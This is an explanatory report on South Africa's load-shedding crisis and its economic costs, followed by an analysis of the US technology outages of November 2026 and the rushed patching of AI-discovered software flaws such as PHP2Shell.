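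If sabotage was a large cause of the power cuts, stations guarded by soldiers should have broken down less. But 2023 was the worst year for load shedding, which might mean that sabotage was a small cause, that the soldiers failed to stop it, or that sabotage fell while neglected machines kept failing. Eskom's new head of generation, recovery plan and lower debt might also explain why breakdowns later declined. Daily Investor's *Andre de Ruyter vs Eskom on how sabotage disappeared* gives two more explanations: Eskom credits a five-step plan by its board, and De Ruyter credits a specialized police unit.

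The question of sabotage came up again during the power cuts of early 2025, and Ramokgopa declined to comment on it. Investigators had confessions, arrests, physical access to every machine and years to work, but still could not say how much of the problem was deliberate. They would probably find it harder to tell if they suspected faulty or malicious software, which would not leave evidence like cut steel.

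### Solar panels, dark clinics and dry taps

South Africans who could afford it made their own electricity. Shops ran diesel generators, and households bought batteries and rooftop solar panels. CSIR puts private solar capacity at 5.8 gigawatts by early 2024, more than Medupi's. The government helped by raising the limit on plants that companies could build without a license from 1 megawatt to 100 megawatts in 2021, and by introducing tax breaks for solar power in 2023.

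The tax break for households covered a quarter of the cost of solar panels, up to R15,000. It did not cover batteries, which keep the lights on after dark, and it did not help people too poor to pay income tax. So during a power cut, a suburb could have lights and working alarms while a township a few kilometers away had neither.

The cuts also varied by city. Cape Town owns a pumped-storage plant, which pumps water uphill when power is plentiful and releases it through turbines when power is scarce. The city could sometimes use the plant to spare its customers up to two stages of load shedding. Most municipalities had nothing similar.

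Public hospitals and clinics suffered more than private businesses with generators. In April 2023 only a fifth of public health facilities were exempt from the cuts. A health workers' union said nurses were working by the light of their phones and keeping vaccines in cooler boxes. Rural hospitals sent patients to larger ones, which became overcrowded, much like San Diego's emergency departments during the Scripps ransomware attack.

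The power cuts caused failures in other services. Water utilities could not pump enough to refill their reservoirs between cuts, so taps ran dry in some areas even when the electricity was on. Mobile phone masts have backup batteries, but thieves stole many of these batteries. Thieves also preferred to steal power cables when the power was off, which left some neighborhoods without electricity after their scheduled cut had ended. The insurer Sanlam reported in 2022 that replacing appliances damaged by power surges after load shedding cost more than replacing those lost in burglaries. One farmer sued Eskom after 40,000 of his chickens suffocated during a power cut.

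### The 2024 election

Residents of Phoenix, near Durban, and Boksburg, near Johannesburg, protested in the streets in January 2023, and campaigners asked a court to declare the power crisis unconstitutional. In the national election of May 2024, the ANC's share of the vote fell from 57.5 to 40.2 percent. The party lost the majority it had held since the end of apartheid in 1994 and had to form a coalition with its main rival.

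Load shedding surely cost the ANC votes, but that result is hard to attribute to the power cuts alone. Unemployment was above 30 percent, and a new party led by former president Jacob Zuma took almost 15 percent of the vote, much of it from the ANC. The power cuts had also stopped two months before the election.

The improvement in Eskom's power supply before polling day was probably real. Diesel and gas generation fell by almost half in 2024, and the cuts did not return until the end of January 2025. But after years of outages, many people reasonably suspected that Eskom was burning expensive diesel to keep the lights on until the vote.

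### Estimates of the economic loss

CSIR estimates that load shedding cost South Africa's economy up to R2.9 trillion in 2023. Some newspapers left out that CSIR calls this an upper limit. For example, *Load shedding crisis costs economy R2.8 trillion in 2023* (Ginindza, 2025) reported it as the actual loss. A loss that large would have equaled about two fifths of the country's gross domestic product (GDP), which was about R7 trillion that year.

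The calculation multiplies the energy cut by a value for each unit:

24,869 GWh × R116,570 per MWh ≈ R2.9 trillion

Both numbers are open to question. The first is calculated as if every stage cut its full amount of power for every hour it was in force. Eskom recorded 16,562 GWh of load shedding, about a third less.

CSIR also gives a lower estimate of R1.25 trillion, based on the power actually cut, but this seems to cover only January to June, since the monthly costs it lists for that period add up to the same total. At the same cost per unit of power cut, the whole year comes to about R1.9 trillion.

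The price matters even more. R116,570 per MWh is R117 per kilowatt-hour, about 60 times the average electricity price and nearly four times the economy's output per kilowatt-hour, which is around R32. An interruption can do more damage than the amount of missing electricity suggests, because food spoils and machines take time to restart. But many businesses have generators, and others can catch up later. The price is also a single national average, so it is the same for a power cut at an operating theater as for one at an empty house.

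Estimates based on economic growth are far smaller. In January 2023 the South African Reserve Bank estimated that load shedding would take up to 2 percentage points off that year's growth, or roughly R140 billion, a twentieth of CSIR's upper limit. This estimate leaves out damage to growth in earlier years. It also leaves out the harm to people who spend their evenings in the dark, because GDP does not measure it, and GDP may even rise when a restaurant buys a generator.

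Small annual losses can also add up. Lungile Mashele, an energy specialist at the Development Bank of Southern Africa, estimates that load shedding reduced GDP by 1 to 1.3 percent a year from 2007, leaving the economy about a fifth smaller than it could have been. Yet load shedding was never the whole explanation for any one bad year. The estimate is hard to verify because nobody knows how fast South Africa would have grown with reliable power.

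### Factories in India

India offers a better way to measure the effect, because its states had different shortages at different times. *How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?* (Allcott, Collard-Wexler and O'Connell, 2016) studied Indian manufacturers over nearly two decades, using changes in the supply of hydroelectric power. A dry year in the hills reduces the electricity available to factories but has little direct effect on how well they make their goods. Comparing states with good and bad power directly would be misleading, since a booming state may run short of electricity because its factories are doing well.

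"How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry? Evidence from India" found that India's average level of shortages, around 7 percent of demand, reduced the average factory's revenue by 5 to 10 percent. Productivity fell much less because a factory without power can save most of its materials, such as cotton or steel, for later, although it may still have to pay idle workers.

South Africa's actual cuts in 2023 were also about 7 percent of demand. If its whole economy had responded as Indian factories did, it would have lost R350 to R700 billion. This check is rough, because mines and offices may respond differently from factories, but it suggests that CSIR's estimates are much too high and that the Reserve Bank's may be too low.

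The burden in India was also unequal. Factories without generators lost far more, and small factories were less likely to own one because small generators cost more per unit of power. Small businesses in South Africa also reported heavy losses. In a 2019 survey of almost 4,000 owners, 40 percent said they had lost at least a fifth of their revenue during load shedding.

### The recovery

Load shedding stopped on 26 March 2024 but returned for short periods in early 2025, the latest of which ended on 16 May 2025. By 30 November 2026 Eskom had gone more than 560 days without it, according to *Eskom surpasses 560 days without load shedding* (2026) by SAnews, the government's news agency. Eskom had about 6,600 MW more than it needed, and had spent 78 percent less on diesel since April than in the same months of 2025.

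Fewer breakdowns account for most of the change. SAnews' *Eskom turns to sustaining gains* (2026) reports that the average capacity lost to unplanned outages fell from 16,167 to 9,092 MW in three years, a gain equal to seven stages of load-shedding. The EAF reached 68 percent, but only for the financial year to date, which began in April. Eskom does most of its planned maintenance in summer, from December on, so the full-year average will probably be lower. Even 68 percent is well below the 2017 level.

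The process that had driven the decline also worked in reverse. With fewer breakdowns, Eskom could spare units for planned maintenance, and it did much more of it in 2024 than in 2023. The better-maintained units then broke down less. The feedback that Kasirzadeh stresses as making accumulating harm worse can also speed up a repair once something starts it.

CSIR credits the end of load shedding in 2024 to better plant performance and lower demand for Eskom's power, and attributes the lower demand mainly to private generation. Demand fell by 6.3 terawatt-hours that year, while coal plants produced 12.3 terawatt-hours more. On that crude comparison, repairs mattered about twice as much as lower demand.

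### Whether private backup weakens the shared grid

People who buy their own backup power may stop demanding that anyone fix the grid. The economist Albert Hirschman made a similar argument about Nigeria's railways in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that competition from trucks had failed to improve the railways because the customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks.

If a power company's richest customers leave, it must charge the others more, because it has to pay for its plants and lines however much electricity it sells. The higher prices give the remaining customers a reason to leave as well. South African electricity prices rose by 190 percent between 2014 and 2024, much faster than inflation.

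South Africa's recovery is evidence against the strong form of this claim. Private solar power grew fastest in 2022 and 2023, and the grid began to improve soon afterward. Solar panels reduced the demand Eskom had to meet during the day, so it could save diesel and stored water for the evening. Most buyers also stayed connected to the grid, because a household battery does not last through a run of cloudy days and a smelter cannot run on rooftop panels. They kept complaining about Eskom because they still depended on it.

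A weaker form of the claim could still be true. Many businesses and wealthy households had owned generators since the first cuts in 2007 and 2008, and the government let Eskom decline for another fifteen years. The government acted most forcefully in 2023, when the cuts outlasted ordinary batteries. Perhaps it would have acted sooner if better-off voters had lacked backup power from the start, but we can't establish that from one country's history.

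Local power cuts fit Hirschman's argument better. After load shedding ended, Eskom kept switching off areas where illegal connections overloaded its equipment, a practice it calls load reduction. At its peak, load reduction affected about 1.69 million of Eskom's 7.2 million customers, many of them in poor areas. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee said it was hard to celebrate fully while these outages continued, according to the Parliament of South Africa (2026). SAnews' *Eskom makes strides towards ending load reduction* (2026) reports that the number affected had fallen to 102,551 by November. Eskom aims to end the practice in 2027.

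*The Consequences of Treating Electricity as a Right* (Burgess, Greenstone and colleagues, 2020) uses evidence from India, especially the poor state of Bihar, to describe a cycle that can keep such an arrangement going. People come to see electricity as something everyone deserves whether or not they pay, so officials tolerate theft and unpaid bills. The distribution company then loses money on each unit it sells, so it supplies power for fewer hours to limit its losses. Customers who pay get the same poor service as those who don't, which gives them less reason to pay, and the losses continue.

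In load shedding, Eskom cut customers off because its plants could not produce enough. A company caught in the Indian circle may instead ration electricity it could easily buy, because selling more would increase its losses, so repairing power stations would not help much. South Africa's load reduction has a similar weakness, since a customer who pays every bill still loses power when neighbors overload the transformer.

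Eskom is installing smart meters, which make theft easier to detect and can limit one household's use without cutting off the whole street. It also offers poor households a small amount of free electricity each month so that fewer of them need an illegal connection. By November 2026, about 561,000 of the 2.1 million eligible customers had registered for the free electricity.

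## The American outages of November 2026

In November 2026, systems failed at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. Within a week Americans were arguing about the cause, as South Africans had for years about their failing power stations. Many people blamed hurried patches (software changes that repair flaws), because AI tools were finding flaws faster than before. The evidence for this is fairly good for the NSA failure, weak for the one at JPMorgan Chase, and almost nonexistent for the two largest, at Microsoft and the FAA.

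By early December the public explanations stood as follows:

| Date | Organization | First explanation | Latest explanation | Evidence of a link to AI-driven patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Partly a failed server upgrade | Hidden defect in a fix from July | None, but the purpose of the fix is unknown |
| 13 November | FAA | Communication problems at control centers | Bad router installation and a flawed fiber line | None |
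| 16 November | United Airlines | Internal system outage | No published cause | None |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Technical issue | Software bug | Secondhand |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | Unchanged | None |
| 17 November | NSA | Routine maintenance | Trouble after patching | Statement by a named official |

### Microsoft's hidden defect

Microsoft 365 is Microsoft's set of online office services, and the outage affected its email service, Exchange Online, the most. Microsoft, which has the server records, dates the outage to 12 November in its *Post Incident Report* (2026). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives 11 November. The outage began at 16:20 UTC, late morning in New York, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. For a while, one of Microsoft's own listings put the start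 more than six hours earlier, apparently by mistake, as Redmond (2026) shows in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*.

The length of the outage depends on what counts as its end. Redmond, who writes a blog about Microsoft 365, was getting email again after nearly 18 hours. Microsoft declared the incident resolved only after almost 36 hours, but it counts the outage as 23 hours and 50 minutes, which is more than two and a half years of the downtime that a 99.9 percent target allows.

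People reach Exchange Online through gateway servers, which pass each connection on to the right place. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that in July Microsoft installed a Windows fix made only for these servers. The fix ran without trouble for more than three months, but it contained what Microsoft later called a "latent defect", which made newer servers with many processor cores freeze under heavy load. Microsoft's lab tests missed the problem because they used less powerful machines and different traffic.

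The conditions arose on 12 November, when nearly 14 percent of the server capacity was out of service, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had shifted onto the same gateways about 15 hours earlier, and North American users were reaching their daily peak. With the same traffic and 14 percent less capacity, each remaining server carries 1 / (1 − 0.14), or about 1.16 times, its usual load. When the first servers froze, an automatic safety system sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then froze too. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding. This was a common-mode failure because the servers shared a defect, but the safety system helped it spread like a cascade.

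Recovery was slow because the waiting traffic overloaded each server as soon as engineers restarted it. Exchange Online is also too large to switch to a different gateway. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a bad change didn't help because this change was months old. Engineers looking for a cause often start with recent changes, and Microsoft at first partly blamed a recent server upgrade. Its preliminary report also attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault, which the final report changed to planned maintenance. Engineers can easily mistake a fault from July for a November problem, and an organization that makes many changes may have several such faults without knowing it.

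Microsoft has said the outage did not stem from "AI / agents", which apparently means that no AI system made the mistake. AI could still have found a flaw that the July fix repaired, and Microsoft has not disclosed what the fix was for. The company may also have rushed its testing in July. But the fix worked for three months, so it is a poor example of the hurried patching that people blamed in November.

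### The FAA's new router

The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* puts the start of the next failure at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, a little over four hours after Microsoft's email recovered. Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centers that direct high-altitude flights had only intermittent radar and communications on both primary and backup lines. The agency stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 2001.

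At first the FAA mentioned only communication issues at several control centers. By Saturday the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, was pointing to work by L3Harris, a contractor that had been updating old technology at a remote site, according to Berger and Rose (2026) in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*. Kite (2026) reported on Sunday in *FAA ground stop* that the FAA and L3Harris were testing routers, the devices that direct network traffic, from sites in Texas and Arkansas. The equipment makers Juniper and Cisco were helping, as was the FBI.

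The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House committee on 1 December that technicians had tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). He said that when they came back on 13 November, a flaw in a fiber optic line made the router hard to configure, and a technician "ultimately forced it through". This flooded a backup copper line with messages, which spread through the network and overwhelmed it.

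L3Harris had given a different explanation the night before, blaming an incompatibility between two types of router and saying it had asked the manufacturer to change the software. Both accounts could be true, though Bedford put more of the blame on the installation than L3Harris did. Another new router, in Texas, had also malfunctioned, which suggests that one technician's impatience was not the only cause.

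The technicians were replacing old network equipment as part of a long overhaul, and neither account involves a security patch. President Trump blamed the age of the air traffic control system, which he called "ancient", and Duffy nearly doubled his funding request for the FAA to $50 billion after the outage. The flood came from a new router, though age may explain why older parts of the network could not cope with it.

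Investigators had unusually good conditions because they knew when and where the failure happened and had a device they could test. The FAA still took 18 days to explain the failure in any detail.

### Brief explanations from United, JPMorgan Chase and Apple

On Monday 16 November, United Airlines lost an internal tool that calculates the weight of departing aircraft, a figure it needs to work out fuel consumption. The outage lasted about an hour, according to *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (Whittaker, 2026). The same day, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase largely froze balances in its Chase banking app and delayed transactions for a couple of hours. The bug also affected other banks, because a payment stuck at one bank does not reach the next.

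Apple's App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare services failed on Tuesday after what the company described as an internal update. Marriott also had trouble with sign-ins to its website and app that day, which it attributed to a technical issue.

These explanations are compatible with almost any cause, including a hurried security patch. Grantham-Philips and colleagues asked the companies for more detail but got no further comment. United's explanation is the least informative, since the public knows which tool failed but not why. Nobody has produced evidence that patching caused the outages at United, Apple or Marriott, but people outside those companies cannot rule it out.

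### The NSA and the October patches

The NSA's classified internal network, NSANet, was also offline on Tuesday. The agency said it had "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). It said its most important capabilities still worked, but did not explain what had gone wrong.

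In October, engineers around the world received an urgent alert about flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected, and that this was what had happened at the NSA.

Of that week's failures, this one has the best evidence connecting it to AI-driven patching. Clayton heads the group of agencies that includes the NSA, and he named a specific set of patches. His account fits the NSA's statement, because installing patches is a normal part of maintenance. But it is one remark in a television interview, and the NSA is unlikely to publish a technical report that would let outsiders check it. The evidence that the NSA was rushing is weaker than the evidence that it was patching, because the alert was at least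 two weeks old by then and the agency described the work as scheduled.

### The dispute over patching

Officials denied that anyone had attacked the systems. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, said there was "zero evidence" that hackers, criminals or foreign states were involved. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) makes the same point, and The Straits Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) reports a similar denial from Clayton. Someone did break into an unclassified CIA system, as the press reported on 24 November, but nobody has publicly connected that breach to the outages.

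Clayton nevertheless suggested that the failures had something in common. According to *Trump faces criticism as allies press the White House for answers* (Cooper, 2026), he said the government believed that organizations were making security upgrades that took longer than planned and ran into unexpected problems. This does not contradict his denial of an attack, because failures can share a cause without anyone coordinating them. Rubio's description of the failures as "different in their causation" is harder to reconcile with Clayton's, unless Rubio meant only the immediate technical faults.

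The Washington Sun reported much the same explanation from people inside the affected organizations, as summarized in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three anonymous sources said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI models had temporarily overwhelmed the systems and caused the outages. Organizations did have more fixes to install, since Microsoft's October update repaired about eight times as many flaws as the one a year earlier. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also blamed the rush to patch.

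Bank of America's CEO, Brian Moynihan, soon gave a similar explanation in public. He attributed recent glitches at banks to AI-related security patching in real time and assured customers that their money was safe, according to Betz (2026), *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. Moynihan knows how large banks handle patches, but he runs a competitor of JPMorgan Chase and may not know what happened inside it. Bankers also have a reason to like this explanation. Breaking an app while protecting customers from hackers sounds better than failing to test software properly, even though both descriptions could fit the same mistake.

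A Fortune headline on 18 November reported that Nicole Perlroth, who writes about cybersecurity, had warned of a "vulnpocalypse", a disaster caused by software vulnerabilities, with the week's failures as "the opening chapter". Her forecast could come true even if patching caused none of the November outages. Raj Rajarajan, who directs a cybersecurity institute in London, also expects more such incidents, partly because AI services need more computing power than much of the infrastructure can easily handle. None of the published explanations for the November failures mentions load from AI.

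Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) disputes the Sun's account. The fact-checking site rated as misleading the claim that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches caused the outages. It rated two implied claims as unproven: that such patching was overwhelming older systems, and that officials were more candid in private than in public. It mainly argues that official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict the anonymous sources.

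The argument works for the FAA, and Bedford's testimony two weeks later strengthened it. It is much weaker for the others, because a software bug can come from a patch and routine maintenance often consists of patching, which is what Clayton described at the NSA.

The Sun's sources were therefore probably right about some of the week's outages. They may have accurately reported what executives told Congress, and the executives may have understood their own systems well. But their explanation does not account for the failures at Microsoft and the FAA, which did most of the damage.

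### Downdetector's figures

No US agency publishes a running count of outages, so journalists turned to Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) found that the site logged 6.4 million US reports in the seven days ending on 17 November, four times as many as in a typical week. Microsoft accounted for almost 3.9 million of them. The other 2.5 million exceeded the typical weekly total of about 1.6 million by a little over half. The Chase outage drew about 90,000 reports, more than twice as many as any other US bank outage that year, and Apple drew about 81,000.

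On 17 November, the last day of the outages, Downdetector flagged 67 US services, the most on any day that year. It flags 16 on a typical day.

Excluding the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's US and British data have fallen since about 2022. Mark Giles, research director at the site's parent company, Ookla, thought the week looked like "a bit of a coincidence" and saw nothing linking the failures. He also described a cycle in which a bank launches new products, spends less on resilience and has more outages, until customers complain and it invests in resilience again. Jedlička expects this kind of correction when people's lives get worse, though here it depends on customers knowing whom to complain to.

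Downdetector's figures depend on people noticing a failure, blaming the right company and reporting it. A Wells Fargo customer waiting for money from Chase might well report a problem at Wells Fargo, even if the fault was at Chase. When United's weight tool failed, passengers saw only a late departure, and few people outside the NSA would have noticed its network outage.

The site also cannot identify the cause of an outage, so a falling total does not show that patching is harmless. If better engineering prevents 20 outages a year while rushed patches cause 10 new ones, the total still falls by 10.

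News coverage can increase the number of reports. Whittaker, who has covered cybersecurity for more than a decade, thinks people become more alert after a big outage, so small ones become news too. He notes that a longer Microsoft outage in September got much less attention. He blames the November failures on computer systems neglected for decades and on the departure of experienced staff who knew how to maintain them. He does not know whether outages have become more common.

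### How often chance produces such a week

Giles's view that the week was mostly a coincidence is easy to test roughly. Downdetector calls an outage large if one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day, and it sees a little more than one of these a week. Suppose the average is 1.2 a week, and that large outages arrive independently, so that one does not make another more likely. The chance of exactly k in a given week is then

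P(k) = e^(−1.2) × 1.2^k / k!

This formula, the Poisson distribution, gives about a 30 percent chance of no large outages in a given week, 36 percent of one, 22 percent of two and 9 percent of three. The remaining 3.4 percent is the chance of four or more, which would happen in about 1.8 weeks a year on average.

Downdetector counted four large outages in the November week. On this calculation, Americans should expect a week that bad about twice a year even if nothing has changed. The November cluster ran from Thursday to Tuesday, but one from Sunday to Friday would have been just as striking. If any seven days in a row can count as a week, the expected number of clusters roughly doubles, to between three and four a year.

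Real outages seem to bunch together somewhat more than the formula predicts. In the past year, Christmas week and one week in June each had five or more large outages. The formula predicts that many in only 0.8 percent of weeks, or about once every two and a half years. Two such weeks in one year could be luck, with a chance of about 6 percent, but outages are probably not quite independent. Over Christmas, for instance, many people shop and stream, and heavy traffic can strain several companies at once.

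One bad week settles little about whether rushed patching made outages more frequent. By the same arithmetic, if patching had doubled the rate to 2.4 large outages a week, about 22 percent of weeks would have four or more. A week like this one would be six or seven times as likely as before, so taken alone it is evidence for the patching explanation. But the doubled rate would also produce about ten large outages in 30 days rather than five, and Downdetector's 30-day count was typical because October had been quiet. The data therefore count against a doubling, but they cannot exclude a rise from 1.2 to 1.4 a week, which would add only about one large outage a month.

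### Rumors, panic buying and distrust

Many Americans did not believe the outages were a coincidence. Cooper reports that even staunch allies of the president accused his administration of lying or hiding the true cause. Tricia McLaughlin, a former spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security, complained about how little the government was telling people. The commentator Meghan McCain wrote that no one who had lived through Covid would believe it was a coincidence. Karoline Leavitt, Trump's former press secretary, advised the White House to be transparent and later praised it for putting Clayton on television.

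Other officials were less reassuring. *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, said he was 98 percent certain that this wasn't a cyberattack. That may have been an honest estimate, but a worried listener could easily have focused on the other 2 percent. Vice President JD Vance dropped out of a conference to attend meetings about the outages, while Trump told reporters that "things like that happen". Someone who heard that the outages were ordinary, and that the vice president had changed his plans because of them, had some reason to suspect that one of those claims was untrue.

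Rumors of a coming blackout spread online without any evidence. Shoppers stocked up on essentials, and analysts thought panic buying was raising sales at the warehouse store chain Costco. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of "unproven theories" about hacking. Some press coverage probably added to the alarm. Fortune said in a 17 November headline that the White House was starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI", while the companies and agencies involved were denying any such attack.

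Buying batteries and bottled water is reasonable, but when millions of people do it in the same week, stores run out, and the empty shelves look like more evidence that basic services are failing. A similar rumor about banks would be more dangerous, because a bank that was sound the day before can fail if enough frightened customers withdraw their money at once.

Officials had to speak before anyone had finished investigating. On 17 November they could truthfully have said that they saw no sign of an attack, that patching had caused trouble at the NSA, and that engineers were still examining the FAA's routers. Clayton came closest to saying this. Microsoft published its final report on 20 November, and Bedford testified on 1 December. By then, many of the people who had rushed to Costco had probably stopped following the story.

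## Rushed repairs of software flaws found by AI

In October 2026, engineers received an urgent alert about two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Security researchers, who call the flaws PHP2Shell, used AI to work out how dangerous they were. When the repair came out on 21 October, a large part of the internet needed it that same day. Engineers have reason to hurry because delay gives attackers more time to break in, but a hurried patch can disrupt a service.

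### From discovery to outage

The trouble starts when AI tools report possible flaws faster than people can deal with them. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, the PHP Foundation (2026) says that the PHP security team had published 15 flaws since the start of July and had also worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a member of this small team reads every report and tries to reproduce the problem before anyone gives a verdict. Large companies have the same problem. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

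Once developers publish a patch, attackers can use it to work out how to break into computers that don't have it yet, and AI tools such as exploit_agent speed this up.

Defenders therefore have less time for testing. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, said in November that the company felt forced to deploy fixes "instantaneously" instead of testing them as carefully as it used to. Nadella's statement is better evidence than most of the commentary on the November outages. For instance, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the head of a software testing company, who thinks companies should test more and stands to profit if they do.

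Many companies also install the patches at worse times. The New York Times reporter Dustin Volz said on a podcast quoted by Barmann that companies used to install them on a Saturday or Sunday night, when fewer people were online, but many now do it in the middle of the week. More people notice if something breaks then.

If an organization goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,000, and hurried testing raises its change failure rate from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, its faults rise from 2 a month to 12. To get back to 2 faults a month, it would have to cut its failure rate below 0.07 percent, about a third of the original rate.

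The causes of faults also become harder to find. An engineer who searches the last day's changes for the cause of an outage has about 33 to check at the old pace and 100 at the new one. If the fault lay hidden for more than three months, as Microsoft's did, the engineer has about 9,000 changes to check instead of 3,000.

However, counts of repaired flaws exaggerate the number of changes. Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November security update repaired 1,252 flaws and that security teams had to weigh the risks of each one. But no organization uses every Microsoft product, and Windows fixes come bundled in a monthly package, so a typical office computer gets a few large updates rather than 1,252 small ones. Bundling also means that a company that finds one bad fix in the package may have to delay all the good ones.

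### PHP2Shell from first signs to leak

PHP limits how much memory each request to a website can use. In the first PHP2Shell flaw, if a request reached this limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker who caused this could run commands on the server without logging in. The second flaw is similar. After a fatal error, PHP could keep using memory that had belonged to an earlier request.

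A developer working for the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the language, noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed repair had a drawback. One might break existing websites, another might give attackers a new way to crash servers, and others would require changes to many add-ons that outsiders maintain. The security team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing the wrong repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation now calls the delay "a structural failure".

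On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI program, reported a way to take over a server through the same weakness. OpenAI independently reported the weakness that day. A person had found the memory problem two years earlier, but it was AI-assisted researchers who showed that it was an emergency.

Developers then spent ten weeks on the repair and gave it to the largest web hosts in advance. They planned to release it to everyone on 22 October, but the flaws' catalog numbers began to circulate online two days earlier. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif had also mistakenly published a video of a working attack. The Foundation moved the release up to 21 October. According to the Foundation, the security company Chainguard gave its customers software containing the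 repair early that day, before the public release. Attackers could then study the repair while nearly everyone else was waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions.

Installing the patch was therefore more rushed than writing it. Many operators spent that Wednesday finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

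### Websites closed as a precaution

Some operators switched their websites off rather than choose between an untested patch and a known flaw. The Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments all took sites offline, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026). *Government websites taken offline over hacking vulnerabilities* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch closures included the parliament's site and DigiD, the login that people in the Netherlands use for taxes, health insurance and much else. Closing DigiD also cut people off from services that had no PHP flaw.

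In Belgium, a school platform, several media sites and an Antwerp hospital's website went down. Notices on the affected sites described the outages as maintenance and did not mention PHP, according to The Brussels Times' *Major websites go offline as critical PHP vulnerability triggers security fears* (2026). Anyone who later counts outages from such notices will record these as routine maintenance and miss the flaw that prompted them.

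The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant noted the next day that many other countries had reacted less drastically. The MoveTheNeedle.news article *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) asks whether the Netherlands acted decisively or accepted needless disruption. The MoveTheNeedle.news site was also down that Wednesday until a technician installed the update.

### What the attackers did

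Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the patch. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said on the day of the release that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates support this, but an attacker who used the flaws in July would have had good reason to keep it secret.

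*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit PHP2Shell multiplied soon after the release. By the morning of 26 October, researchers in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries. Very few seem to have worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, but the researcher who ran the decoys had deliberately made them easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency, but withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm how the intruders got in.

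The most serious attack that researchers have described took place on 25 October. A suspected China-linked attacker targeted firewalls, which are meant to keep intruders out of a network, because one large manufacturer's model runs PHP. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), the attacker found about 19,000 firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet, narrowed these to 240 in four countries and took over 25, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. The attacker seems to have used AI to write many of the scripts.

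Those firewalls used PHP 8.0, and the PHP project no longer repairs versions older than 8.2. The October release could not have protected them, however quickly their owners acted. The owners needed either a separate fix from the manufacturer or to block outsiders from the management page.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. Countries that closed fewer sites do not seem to have suffered mass break-ins, so many of the closures were probably unnecessary in hindsight. But on 21 October officials could not know how hard the flaws would be to exploit. The security company Trail of Bits later said it had built an attack that worked reliably on ordinary servers, but it kept the attack private. If a criminal had built the same attack first, the Dutch government would look prudent. Whittaker credits the coordinated release and luck, and thinks there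 may be less luck next time.

### Tripled discoveries and negative time to exploit

In November, Nicole Perlroth wrote that companies were patching so fast because AI had tripled the pace of software flaw discoveries from the previous year and the mean time to exploit a flaw had fallen to minus seven days. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, reports that her posts drew more than a million views.

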